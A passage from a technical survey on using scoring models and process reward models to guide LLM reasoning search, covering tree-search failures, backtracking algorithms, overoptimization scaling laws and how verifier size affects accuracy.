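| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, with no level 5 problems in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

With many samples, search lost far more on hard problems than on easy ones, even though it is supposed to help most when correct solutions are rare. One likely reason is that solutions from a search, unlike independent samples, often share their early steps, so a single early mistake can spoil many of them. The process reward models did worse than the value models, which Yu and colleagues suspect was due to noisy training data and some missing step labels.

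#### Finding the failed selections

To find out why searches failed, the researchers examined every selection in searches that used value models and kept 8 of 64 prefixes. They had the generator complete each prefix 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and counted the prefix as valid if any of these completions, or rollouts, reached the right answer. They attributed a failure to selection if there were valid prefixes at some step but the search kept none of them, and to generation if the generator had produced no valid prefix at some step.

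Selection accounted for 77% to 89% of failures, depending on the model and benchmark. These shares are approximate because rollouts can reach the right answer by luck or miss valid prefixes. For a prefix with a value of 0.2, four rollouts all fail 41% of the time, and sixteen all fail 3%.

As the number of candidates for the first step rose to 256, more problems had at least one valid candidate, but the scoring models' success at keeping a valid one barely improved, leveled off or fell. They failed most often when few of the candidates were valid.

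#### Two ways to rely less on the scores

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first randomly selects which prefixes to keep, favoring those with higher scores. A temperature setting controls how much the scores matter. The second completes each prefix once and uses the same scoring model to score the complete solution. The search can use this score alone or combine it with the prefix's score.

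The table shows how much each remedy raised the share of selections that kept a valid prefix, in percentage points.

| Remedy | GSM8K | MATH | Level 4, absent from training | Level 5, absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, temperature 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| Random choice, temperature 10 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Equal mix of prefix score and completed-solution score | 1.3 | −0.8 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
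| Completed-solution score only | 1.8 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 2.5 |

At a temperature of 10, the scores hardly affect which prefixes are drawn. If scores run from 0 to 1, a prefix with the highest possible score is only about 1.1 times as likely to be drawn as one with the lowest. This means that on MATH, keeping eight prefixes almost at random preserved a valid one more often than keeping the eight with the highest scores, probably because the highest-scoring prefixes resemble each other and share the same mistake. Scores for completed solutions also worked best when the search ignored the prefix scores altogether.

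These gains apply to single selections, and Yu and colleagues don't report how the gains affect final accuracy. They also didn't vary the scoring model's size, although they suggest that a larger model might make fewer of these mistakes.

### How accurate must the scoring model be?

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) measured how accurate a scoring model has to be for tree search to be worthwhile. CodeLlama-13B wrote database queries for two benchmarks, Spider and Bird, and short programs for GSM8K problems. The researchers compared tree search with re-ranking (another name for best-of-N) of five candidates.

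The first experiment simulated scoring models of different accuracy. Each simulated model gave programs their correct scores, except in a chosen share of cases, where it gave the opposite score. Tree search did worse than re-ranking when at most 80% of the scores were correct. At 90%, its performance rose sharply and it began to do better than re-ranking. Tree search also took at least 10 to 20 times as long.

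Most real scoring models gave a correct program a higher score than an incorrect one less than 90% of the time. The table shows the rate for each model.

| Scoring model | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 54.0% | 44.6% | 48.6% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, shown the result of running each program | 90.0% | 89.2% | 76.5% |

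The larger CodeLlama model was more accurate than the smaller one on all three benchmarks, but running the programs helped GPT-3.5 on database queries far more than the extra parameters helped CodeLlama. GPT-4 passed 90% on GSM8K but was too expensive to use in the full search. With the scoring models Chen and colleagues did use, tree search never beat re-ranking by a statistically significant margin. On Spider, for example, a fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B that saw the programs' results reached 67.5% with tree search and 70.3% with re-ranking. Even with perfect scores, tree search raised accuracy on Spider only from 71.0% to 76.2%.

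The 90% threshold is not a general rule. The simulated errors were random, while real scoring models tend to repeat the same mistakes. The tree search also completed each partial program before scoring it, because the language models judged partial programs poorly in early trials. Scoring partial programs directly may therefore require even greater accuracy.

*When Reasoning Beats Scale* (Anjum, 2025), a follow-up on 400 Spider queries, tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reasons before it gives a verdict. With this model re-ranking the candidates, 56.0% of the resulting queries were correct, compared with 54.0% for CodeLlama-13B. But it ranked only 51% of pairs correctly, or 78% after a check that each query runs, so it too fell well short of 90%. Anjum did not test tree search.

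### Do newer scoring models make search worthwhile?

Scoring models trained on reasoning steps have improved since then, but using them to guide search still doesn't reliably beat checking answers at the end. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the process reward model made for it on 23 sets of math problems.

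| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote over 8 solutions | 71.4% |
| Best of 8, using the score of the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam search, keeping 4 prefixes | 71.9% |
| Keeping 1 prefix, with 6 proposals per step | 71.6% |
| Keeping 1 prefix, with 20 proposals per step | 71.2% |

Beam search was not significantly worse than best-of-N, but it generated many more tokens. Keeping a single prefix was significantly worse, and more proposals per step didn't help. At least one of the eight sampled solutions was correct on 79.8% of problems, so better selection could have improved accuracy.

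The correlation between the model's scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Cinquin and colleagues attribute the difference to poor scoring of early steps. Part of it is unavoidable, however, because an early prefix may lead to either a right or a wrong answer. Even a perfect estimate of the prefix's value can't predict the outcome as well as a check of the finished solution can.

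Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*. They tested three generators with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. Keeping four prefixes and scoring them with a process reward model raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points over a single sampled solution. When they instead scored prefixes by how predictable the text was, accuracy stayed flat for one generator and fell by 5.4 and 3.9 points for the other two. Better scores can therefore make a useless search helpful. The comparison doesn't show that the search would beat best-of-N with the same amount of computation.

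Dalal and colleagues also derive a limit on the number of candidates worth comparing at each step:

largest useful number = 1 + e^(g²/2)

Here g is the difference in quality between correct and incorrect candidates, divided by the typical scoring error. The limit is about 3 candidates for g = 1, 8 for g = 2 and 91 for g = 3, so a modest improvement in scoring could allow a much wider search.

The exact numbers deserve little weight because the formula assumes that only one candidate is correct, however many the generator proposes. If a fixed share of candidates were correct, a larger pool would not lower accuracy when scoring errors are normally distributed, which is also true of best-of-N. Purely random scores wouldn't lower accuracy either, so if the losses with predictability scores are not due to chance, they suggest that those scores systematically favored worse steps.

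### How small errors add up

Even slight errors in value estimates can have large effects over many steps. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, analyze a search that draws each next step at random, with a probability proportional to

generator's probability of the step × estimated value of the resulting prefix

If the values are exact, this method produces only correct solutions, in the same proportions as the generator would. In their example, the values are slightly off. A generator writes strings using the equally likely letters a, b and c, and a string is correct if it contains no c, so every correct string should be equally common. But the scoring model overrates any prefix that ends in a, say by 10%.

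The search then picks *a* with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, instead of 50%. This bias is small for a single choice, but it pushes every choice in the same direction. Total variation distance measures how far the distribution of the resulting strings is from the intended one, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). It is about 0.19 for strings of 100 letters, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000.

All of these strings are still correct, so the damage is only to the mix of solutions. In another example, the solutions themselves get worse. The generator writes zeros and ones, and more ones earn a higher reward, but the scoring model gives each prefix the value of the prefix one step earlier. Both possible next steps then have the same score, so the scores can't guide the choice between them. A search that can go back could still use the scores, because they reflect each choice one step later.

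#### Backtracking with VGB

Rohatgi and colleagues propose an algorithm called VGB that can undo earlier steps. It adapts a method that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989 for sampling from very large sets. VGB works as follows:

1. It starts with the problem and no reasoning steps.
2. It gives each possible next step a weight equal to the generator's probability of the step times the score of the resulting prefix. It gives the option of deleting the latest step a weight equal to the current prefix's score.
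3. It stays where it is with probability 1/2. Otherwise, it picks one of these moves at random, in proportion to the weights.
4. It repeats the second and third steps a set number of times. If it ends on a complete solution, it returns that solution. If not, it starts again.

Suppose the current prefix has a score of 0.60 and the generator is equally likely to write either of two next steps. If these lead to scores of 0.80 and 0.40, their weights are 0.40 and 0.20. These add up to 0.60, the same as the weight for going back, so the algorithm moves forward half the time. If the next scores are only 0.20 and 0.10, the forward weights add up to 0.15, and the algorithm goes back 80% of the time. It thus tends to go back when a prefix turns out worse than its score suggested.

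Errors in the prefix scores don't distort the final mix of solutions, because the forward and backward moves between two prefixes balance out. In the long run, the algorithm visits each complete solution in proportion to the generator's probability of writing it times the solution's final score. The prefix scores affect only how long this takes.

#### What VGB guarantees and costs

The strongest guarantee requires an exact check of complete solutions, such as a full set of tests for a program. It also requires every prefix score to be within some factor c of the true value. For solutions with H steps, the number of moves needed in one run is then roughly proportional to

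H² × c⁴

A run may end on an incomplete solution and have to be repeated, which raises the total to about H³, although a refinement brings it back to H². For 30 steps, H² is 900 and H³ is 27,000, before counting the effect of c and other constants. Beam search would make only 30 selections, but it has no such guarantee. Drawing whole solutions can be far slower when correct ones are rare. In the three-letter example, only about one 30-letter string in 190,000 doesn't contain the letter "c".

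Most verifier-guided reasoning has no exact final check. For this case, Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker result that requires the scores to be accurate only on average. The result ensures that most of the desired solutions are not much rarer in VGB's output than they should be, so best-of-N could still find them. But the number of moves now grows with H⁵, which is 24 million for 30 steps.

The experiments were small, and none involved mathematical word problems or competition problems. VGB matched the intended mix of solutions better than step-by-step sampling on the letter task, and it balanced accuracy and variety well when completing strings of brackets. With a 0.5-billion-parameter generator, it produced Python test cases with a more accurate spread of lengths. It usually needed more computation. A better mix of solutions may not mean more right answers. In *Reject, Resample, Repeat*,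 Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a related method that repeatedly copies promising prefixes and drops others. Their theory predicted how closely the method's output matched the intended mix, but not always its final accuracy.

### A stronger scoring model or a more tolerant search?

Keeping prefixes that differ from each other is a way to tolerate errors with less computation. Joo and Klabjan choose the set of prefixes with the highest total score after subtracting a penalty, which is larger when the prefixes are more similar. Suppose the search can keep two prefixes for Tim's problem. Two candidates price the bundle at $8 and score 0.90 and 0.89, and a third correctly prices it at $16 and scores 0.85. Ordinary beam search keeps both $8 prefixes and drops the correct one. With an illustrative penalty of 0.40 for a near-identical pair and 0.28 for an unrelated pair, the two $8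 prefixes total 1.39, while the better $8 prefix and the $16 prefix total 1.47, so the search keeps the correct one.

The method improved search by 17% to 35% on average without retraining the scoring model, and it beat the alternatives in 14 of 16 settings. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) uses a similar approach for process reward models that are overconfident early on. When the prefixes become too alike, its search gives their scores less influence, which improved results by up to 50% over strong baselines.

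Tolerance keeps more options open, but the system still has to select a correct solution at the end, and it uses computation on prefixes that a better scoring model would discard. Dalal and colleagues argue that improving the scores is far more effective than widening the search. Their experiments support this when a trained process reward model replaces predictability scores, but they did not compare scoring models of different sizes.

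The benefit of a training method may also depend on the scoring model's size. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) paired scoring models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters with the same 1.7-billion-parameter generator. Its training method had the clearest advantage with the larger scoring model and a wide search, where it beat an outcome value model by 4.9% on both benchmarks.

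In the analysis of VGB, halving the largest scoring error, from a factor of four to a factor of two, cuts the bound on the number of moves by a factor of 16, which suggests how much search better scores can replace. A stronger scoring model therefore helps even a search designed to tolerate errors, provided that its largest errors shrink and not just its average error. For scoring models like the 7-billion-parameter ones in these tests, checking complete solutions is the safer default. Step-by-step search makes most sense when the system can generate only a few complete solutions or the generator rarely completes a correct one. In those cases, the results from Yu and colleagues support keeping a varied set of prefixes.

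## When does a stronger scoring model raise final accuracy?

Early comparisons of scoring-model size gave conflicting results. Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small scoring model beat the reverse pairing, but *TinyGSM* (2023) reports the opposite for much smaller models on the same benchmark, GSM8K. A 125-million-parameter generator with a 1.3-billion-parameter scoring model reached 76.1% accuracy, compared with 71.7% for the reverse pairing.

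The generators may explain the difference. In *TinyGSM*, enlarging the generator from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters raised its own accuracy by only about 6%, whereas Cobbe and colleagues' generators improved markedly with size. If this explanation is right, extra parameters help most in whichever model is limiting the system's accuracy.

### How much selection can a scoring model take?

Cobbe and colleagues also found that, with a 6-billion-parameter scoring model, accuracy rose as the number of candidates per problem increased to about 400, then began to fall.

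Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this turning point depends on the scoring model. They used reward models that learn from pairs of responses to predict which one a person would prefer. Human judgments are expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people, and its ratings, called gold scores, counted as the truth. The researchers trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its choices. Each of these then picked the best of n responses, and the gold score showed how good the pick really was. The results followed a simple formula:

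gold score = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection shifts the output away from the generator's usual responses. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. As n increases, d grows slowly, from 0 at n = 1 to 1.4 at n = 16 and 2.4 at n = 1,000. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the scoring model's errors reduce the gain. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls.

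A small change in β greatly changes the number of candidates at which quality peaks. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality peaks at about 150 candidates. If a better scoring model lowers β to 0.20, the peak moves to about 1,400 candidates and is 25% higher.

In the experiments, larger reward models reached higher gold scores, and α and β changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the reward model's size. A 6-billion-parameter generator gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but quality peaked at almost the same d for both.

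Size may matter mainly because larger scoring models score more accurately. Gao and colleagues found that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons held up about equally well under selection, whether that loss came from more parameters or more training data. They describe this evidence as weak.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and asked how much the training data limits the gain. Their reward models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the gold scores. The largest achievable gain grew roughly as

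√(the smaller of log M and d²)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data. Once d² exceeds log M, further selection brings no benefit. More data pushes this limit up only slowly, and going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 25%.

The proof covers any way of learning from the comparisons, so a larger scoring model can't avoid the limit by using the data better. But the proof assumes that the quality of each response is unrelated to that of any other, so nothing is known about responses missing from the comparisons. A pretrained language model has relevant knowledge about unseen responses, and a larger one usually has more. The limit is therefore best read as applying to what a model can learn from the comparisons. Both studies also measured general preferences between responses, which are less clearly defined than correctness.

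### Fifteen models checking each other's solutions

For answers that are either right or wrong, the most systematic evidence comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou et al., ICLR 2026). The study tested GPT-4o and 14 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model acted as both generator and scoring model, which gives 225 pairings. The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable than any of these 15.

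The 12 benchmarks contain 2,347 math problems, 1,196 knowledge questions, and 901 questions that require reasoning about a text or a scientific problem. Each generator wrote 64 solutions to every problem. The scoring models judged eight of these, four correct and four incorrect where possible, and wrote a check before each verdict. The researchers defined a problem's difficulty by the average success rate of all 15 models.

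Across all problems, models that solved more also scored with higher balanced accuracy (guessing gives 0.5), and the relationship was nearly linear. But the relationship changed when Zhou and colleagues separated the problems by difficulty.

| Problems | Average success rate | How scoring accuracy changes as solving ability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10–30% | In math, it rises at first and levels off near 0.65. In the other two areas, it stays flat. |
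| Medium | 40–50% | It rises steadily, with a correlation above 0.9. |
| Easy | 80–90% | It rises steadily until the model solves about 90% of the problems, then much faster. |

Much of this pattern arises because scoring models compare each candidate with their own answer, which may be wrong. In one example, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. Qwen2.5-3B gave the right answer, 1/3. GPT-4o, a far more capable model, calculated 1/5 and marked the solution as incorrect.

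On medium problems, every increase in solving ability removes some of these mistakes. Even the best models solve at most about 60% of hard problems, and Zhou and colleagues argue that reliable scoring requires a higher solve rate. This explains why scoring accuracy is low, but not why it stops rising. On math problems with a success rate of 20–30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a scoring accuracy of about 0.7. The evidence for the plateau also comes from only a handful of models, since few of the fifteen could solve many hard problems.

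Comparing answers can even score worse than guessing, as happened on hard questions with three or four options. Suppose a scoring model always picks a wrong option on three-option questions. It rejects every correct candidate and accepts about half of the incorrect ones, because its wrong answer matches theirs half the time. Its balanced accuracy is then 0.25.

Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest math problems, but their scoring accuracy differed by about 0.1. It is surprising that they miss errors on these problems, since a model that can solve a problem should easily reject wrong answers to it. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how well a model detects subtle mistakes in reasoning it didn't write, which its success rate at solving problems doesn't measure.

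### Why are a strong generator's errors harder to catch?

The generator affects error detection even more than problem difficulty does. As generators got stronger, scoring models accepted a slightly larger share of their correct solutions but rejected a much smaller share of their incorrect ones. When Qwen2.5-72B scored math solutions, it rejected 68% of the incorrect ones from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B.

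The formula for the accuracy of accepted answers shows how much this matters. Suppose both generators are right 40% of the time and the scoring model accepts 90% of correct solutions.

| Generator | False positive rate | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.192) = 65% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83% | 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.498) = 42% |

The same scoring model adds 25 percentage points for the weaker generator and 2 for the stronger one. However, a stronger generator would normally be right more often. If Qwen3-32B were right 80% of the time, filtering would raise its accuracy to 81%, still well above the weaker generator's 65%. The stronger generator can therefore still be the better choice, even though the scoring model is worse at detecting its errors and so helps it less.

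Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to the kinds of errors that generators make. Weak generators often make mistakes that are easy to see. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had to find the probability that two numbers chosen from the first six primes have an even sum. It correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but later counted this case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B rejected the solution. A strong generator is more likely to overlook a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake, so no later line looks wrong.

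To test this explanation, the researchers had another language model search 98,782 incorrect solutions for contradictions, basic math errors and missing final answers. The stronger the generator, the fewer of its incorrect solutions contained any of these flaws.

Mistakes in the answer keys could account for part of the decline. If the key is wrong, a strong generator's correct solution counts as an error, and a scoring model that accepts it appears to have missed that error. Zhou and colleagues checked carefully whether answers matched the key, but this check does not reveal errors in the key itself. The decline is not simply due to strong generators failing only on hard problems, because the comparison used problems on which every generator had made at least one error.

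The pattern held for a newer model with 235 billion parameters, for different prompts, and for two Qwen3 models that reason at length before giving a verdict. However, unlike the other models, the reasoning models got better at catching errors as problems became easier.

### When does GPT-4o add little over a small model?

Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B to see when a stronger scoring model improves the final answers. The two models' verification gains were similar in three situations:

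- On very easy problems, both models recognize nearly all correct solutions, and there are few errors left to remove.
- On very hard problems, GPT-4o is hardly more accurate than the small model.
- With strong generators, both models miss most of the errors.

In all three cases, neither model's gain was more than about 10 percentage points. The small model can replace GPT-4o here mostly because GPT-4o doesn't help much either. On the reasoning questions, Qwen2.5-7B rejected a larger share of the strongest generator's errors than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o was still slightly more accurate overall because it accepted more correct solutions.

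A strong scoring model helps most when the generator is weak to middling and the problems are within its reach. On 181 fairly easy math problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap fell to 2.5 points. Across all problems, filtering typically closed 30–50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator.

This also affects whether it is better to use an expensive model to write solutions or to check them. On the same 181 problems, solutions by Qwen3-4B that passed a check by GPT-4o were right 95.4% of the time, about the same as solutions by GPT-4o itself (95.2%). GPT-4o used an average of 193 tokens per prompt for checking and 482 for writing. But Qwen3-4B was already right 93.8% of the time without a check, so the example provides little evidence about problems where the small model struggles.

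### What happens when only the scoring model's size changes?

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B differ in training as well as size, so a comparison within one model family comes closer to isolating size. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a scoring system that checks each solution forward from the premises and backward from the answer, and can run Python code to test a calculation. They used it with three sizes of Qwen3 to choose among the same candidates. The table shows the percentage of problems for which the chosen solution was correct.

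| Scoring model | MATH500, best of 32 | MATH500, best of 64 | MATH500, best of 128 | Gaokao 2023, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 59.8 | 63.2 | 62.2 | 43.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 64.8 | 67.4 | 68.0 | 48.3 |
| 4 billion | 73.8 | 76.2 | 79.0 | 57.4 |

Gaokao 2023 is a set of problems from Chinese university entrance exams. Accuracy rose with model size in every column. With the largest model, accuracy also kept rising as the pool grew from 64 to 128 candidates. With the smallest, it fell by a point, which could easily be chance on 500 problems.

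The 11-point gain from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters probably overstates the effect of size. The paper describes the comparison as one without extra training, but the figures for the 4-billion-parameter model are identical to those for the version trained for scoring. With an ordinary prompt and no such training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 72.4% on MATH500 with 128 candidates. That is 4.4 points more than the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached with the full checking procedure, so size probably accounts for at least 4.4 of the 11 points.

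#### Size and specialization in law

In *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks*, Romano, Schwarz and Giofrè (2025) tested reward models outside mathematics, on five sets of multiple-choice legal questions. They trained outcome reward models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on the same mixture of general and legal data, and also tested several existing reward models.

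The 70-billion-parameter legal model was consistently better than the 8-billion one. Specialization also helped mainly at the larger size, where the legal model beat general-purpose reward models on many of the benchmarks. The small legal model was barely ahead of them. One possible reason is that a small model can't fully use the legal training data, but the study doesn't test this.

The benefit depended heavily on the generator. The table shows each method's relative gain over a majority vote, in percent, with 16 candidates per question.

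| Scoring model and method | Llama 3B generator | Llama 8B generator | Llama 70B generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion process reward model, several subjects, best-of-N | 2.94 | 0.16 | 1.56 |
| 70-billion outcome reward model, legal, best-of-N | 4.46 | 2.22 | 1.20 |
| 72-billion process reward model, math, tree search | 4.00 | 2.00 | −0.06 |

Both large scoring models beat the small one with the two smaller generators, but the small one did slightly better with the 70-billion-parameter generator. These three rows differ in training and method as well as size, but the shrinking gains from the large scoring models fit what Zhou and colleagues found in mathematics.

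### Do the same limits apply to newer models?

Tests with models from 2026 have mostly used mathematical proofs, which are judged on every step rather than only on the final answer. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to write proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, and to judge 888 proofs that mathematicians had already marked as valid or invalid. The table shows seven of the models, and its last column applies the acceptance formula to a generator whose proofs are valid 40% of the time.

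| Model | Undergraduate proof score | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy of accepted proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 64.5 | 78.9% | 26.7% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 78.1% | 29.4% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 94.0% | 51.0% | 55% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.5 | 82.5% | 33.1% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.0 | 91.5% | 44.8% | 58% |
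| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5 | 95.2% | 61.3% | 51% |

The best model at writing proofs is also the best at filtering them, but the other models rank very differently on the two tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored almost three times as high as gpt-oss-120b at writing proofs, yet filtering with either would give the same accuracy. Both accept most invalid proofs. GLM-5.2 is worse than Opus at writing proofs but would be a much better filter.

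Part of this could be due to differences in strictness. A single verdict per proof gives only one point on each model's ROC curve, and a model that accepts too many proofs might do well with a stricter prompt or a higher threshold. The test was also unusually hard, because Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs on which a scoring model had given conflicting verdicts across repeated runs.

A scoring model can correctly reject an invalid proof without properly identifying what is wrong with it. When the researchers also required the explanation to agree with the mathematicians' analysis, the average true negative rate fell by 12.3 points.

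Size had a clearer effect on olympiad problems. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four open models of 20 to 122 billion parameters. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its low reasoning setting. Nearly all of the gap between the open and frontier models came from accepting flawed proofs, which the open models did more often by 13.3 percentage points on average. The two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points.

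For selection, a lower false positive rate is the more valuable improvement. Suppose two scoring models both accept 90% of correct proofs, but one has a false positive rate of 30% and the other 16.7%. If the generator is right 40% of the time, 67% of the proofs accepted by the first model are correct, compared with 78% for the second. A gap of about ten points in balanced accuracy between the smallest and largest models can therefore affect the final answers substantially.

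The frontier models were also more consistent than the open models, which were up to 25 percentage points less likely to give the same verdict three times in a row on the same proof. But the prompt could matter more than the model. One prompt that demanded strict step-by-step grading cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by up to 27.3 points, because it led the model to reject many correct proofs.

### Can a scoring model beat a majority vote?

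A positive verification gain shows only that selection beats picking a candidate at random. A majority vote often does too, without a scoring model. In the legal study, the 70-billion-parameter legal model improved on the vote by 1.2% on average with the largest generator, but the whole gain came from one benchmark. Its questions have 32 possible answers, and the relative gain there was 10.2%. On the other four benchmarks, which have two to eight options, accuracy was about 1% lower than the vote's on average. Romano and colleagues suggest that voting works well when there are few possible answers and fails when both correct and incorrect answers are spread over many.

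*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) examines the same question for videos, with scoring models that range from the small Phi-3.5-V to the frontier model GPT-5.6 Sol. For each question, Qwen3.5-27B watched a video and produced eight candidate answers. The scoring model then watched the video too and picked one. A scoring model that is good at the task could ignore the candidates and answer the question itself, so the researchers also had each scoring model answer without seeing any candidates.

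The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Video-Holmes, a set of 1,837 questions with six options each. A majority vote scored 58.9%, and at least one of the eight candidates was correct for 78.8% of the questions.

| Scoring model | Answering alone | Choosing a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-V | 32.5 | 51.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 39.7 | 57.3 |
| InternVL3-38B | 47.7 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1 | 62.0 |
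| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.4 | 61.9 |

Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at choosing among the candidates, but only the two frontier models beat the vote. Within the InternVL3 family, going from 8 to 38 billion parameters added 1.3 points, which left the model just short of the vote. The weakest models gained the most from seeing the candidates because they did so badly without them. Phi-3.5-V gained 19.3 points but remained 7.1 points behind the vote.

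Even the frontier models' advantage over the vote is modest. These models sometimes gave an answer that was not among the candidates. When such answers are not counted as correct selections, the largest gain over the vote is no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

On TempCompass, another video benchmark, Muse Spark 1.1 chose the right answer from the candidates for 87.2% of questions, compared with 79.2% for the vote. But it scored about one point higher when it answered alone, so the system would have been more accurate and used less compute without the candidates.

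No scoring model in the study beat the vote when the vote's accuracy was already above about 87%. On VRBench, where the vote scored about 91%, GPT-5.6 Sol lowered accuracy by 1.6 points and Muse Spark 1.1 by 3.3. The 87% figure is a rough guide because it comes from only two sets of candidates. Scoring models can also fail to help when the vote is less accurate. On MLVU-Test, where the vote scored about 73%, neither frontier model significantly improved on it, and the researchers have no explanation.

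#### The scoring model's resemblance to the generator

A scoring model also needs to make different mistakes from the generator. On TempCompass, when Qwen3.5-27B chose among its own answers, it picked the most common one 95.1% of the time and was not significantly more accurate than majority voting.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports the same problem more generally. Models tend to favor solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and the gain from verification falls as the generator and the scoring model become more alike. Better problem solvers were usually more accurate scoring models, but they gained little from checking their own solutions and were more useful for checking those from other model families. Switching to a larger scoring model from the generator's own family may therefore raise final accuracy less than the larger model's scoring accuracy suggests.

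### Measuring the benefit in advance

The benefit of a stronger scoring model depends on the generator, the problems and the number of candidates, so a small labeled sample is a better guide to it than parameter count. Once the candidates have been generated, measuring the accuracy of a majority vote on that sample takes almost no extra computation. If that accuracy is already very high, *Selecting or Solving?* recommends not using a scoring model. Otherwise, the same sample can show whether a larger scoring model improves accuracy enough to be worth using.

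Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B as scoring models. They measured both models' balanced accuracy on half of the problems, then used them to filter solutions to the other half. On the hardest problems, the two models were almost equally accurate, and filtering with GPT-4o improved the final answers only slightly more than filtering with Qwen2.5-7B. On problems that were hard but not the hardest, GPT-4o was clearly more accurate and improved the final answers much more than Qwen2.5-7B did.

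## How can a smaller scoring model match a larger one?

A larger scoring model uses more compute for every candidate it scores, so researchers have looked for ways to reach the same accuracy with less. They have trained small models on labeled steps, let them reason for longer, read their scores in finer detail, combined several of them, and used a stronger check only for doubtful cases. In at least one test, each method has brought a scoring system close to one that uses more compute, but several of the methods fail on errors that the small model misses every time.

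### Training on labeled steps

Instead of paying people to label reasoning steps, as Lightman and colleagues did, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, used repeated checks by a language model:

1. Qwen2.5-14B wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 math problems.
2. Qwen3-32B checked each solution 16 times without seeing the correct answer, marking every step as correct or incorrect.
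3. The majority of the 16 marks decided each step's label.
4. Another copy of Qwen2.5-14B learned to predict these labels from about 63,000 examples.

The researchers also labeled 788 steps themselves, without looking at the model's labels. The majority labels agreed with theirs on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for labels from a single check.

The trained model was tested on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 math solutions in which a scoring model must find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a model that calls every solution correct scores zero.

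| Scoring model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, no step training | 69.3 | 53.3 | 45.0 | 41.3 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, no step training | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
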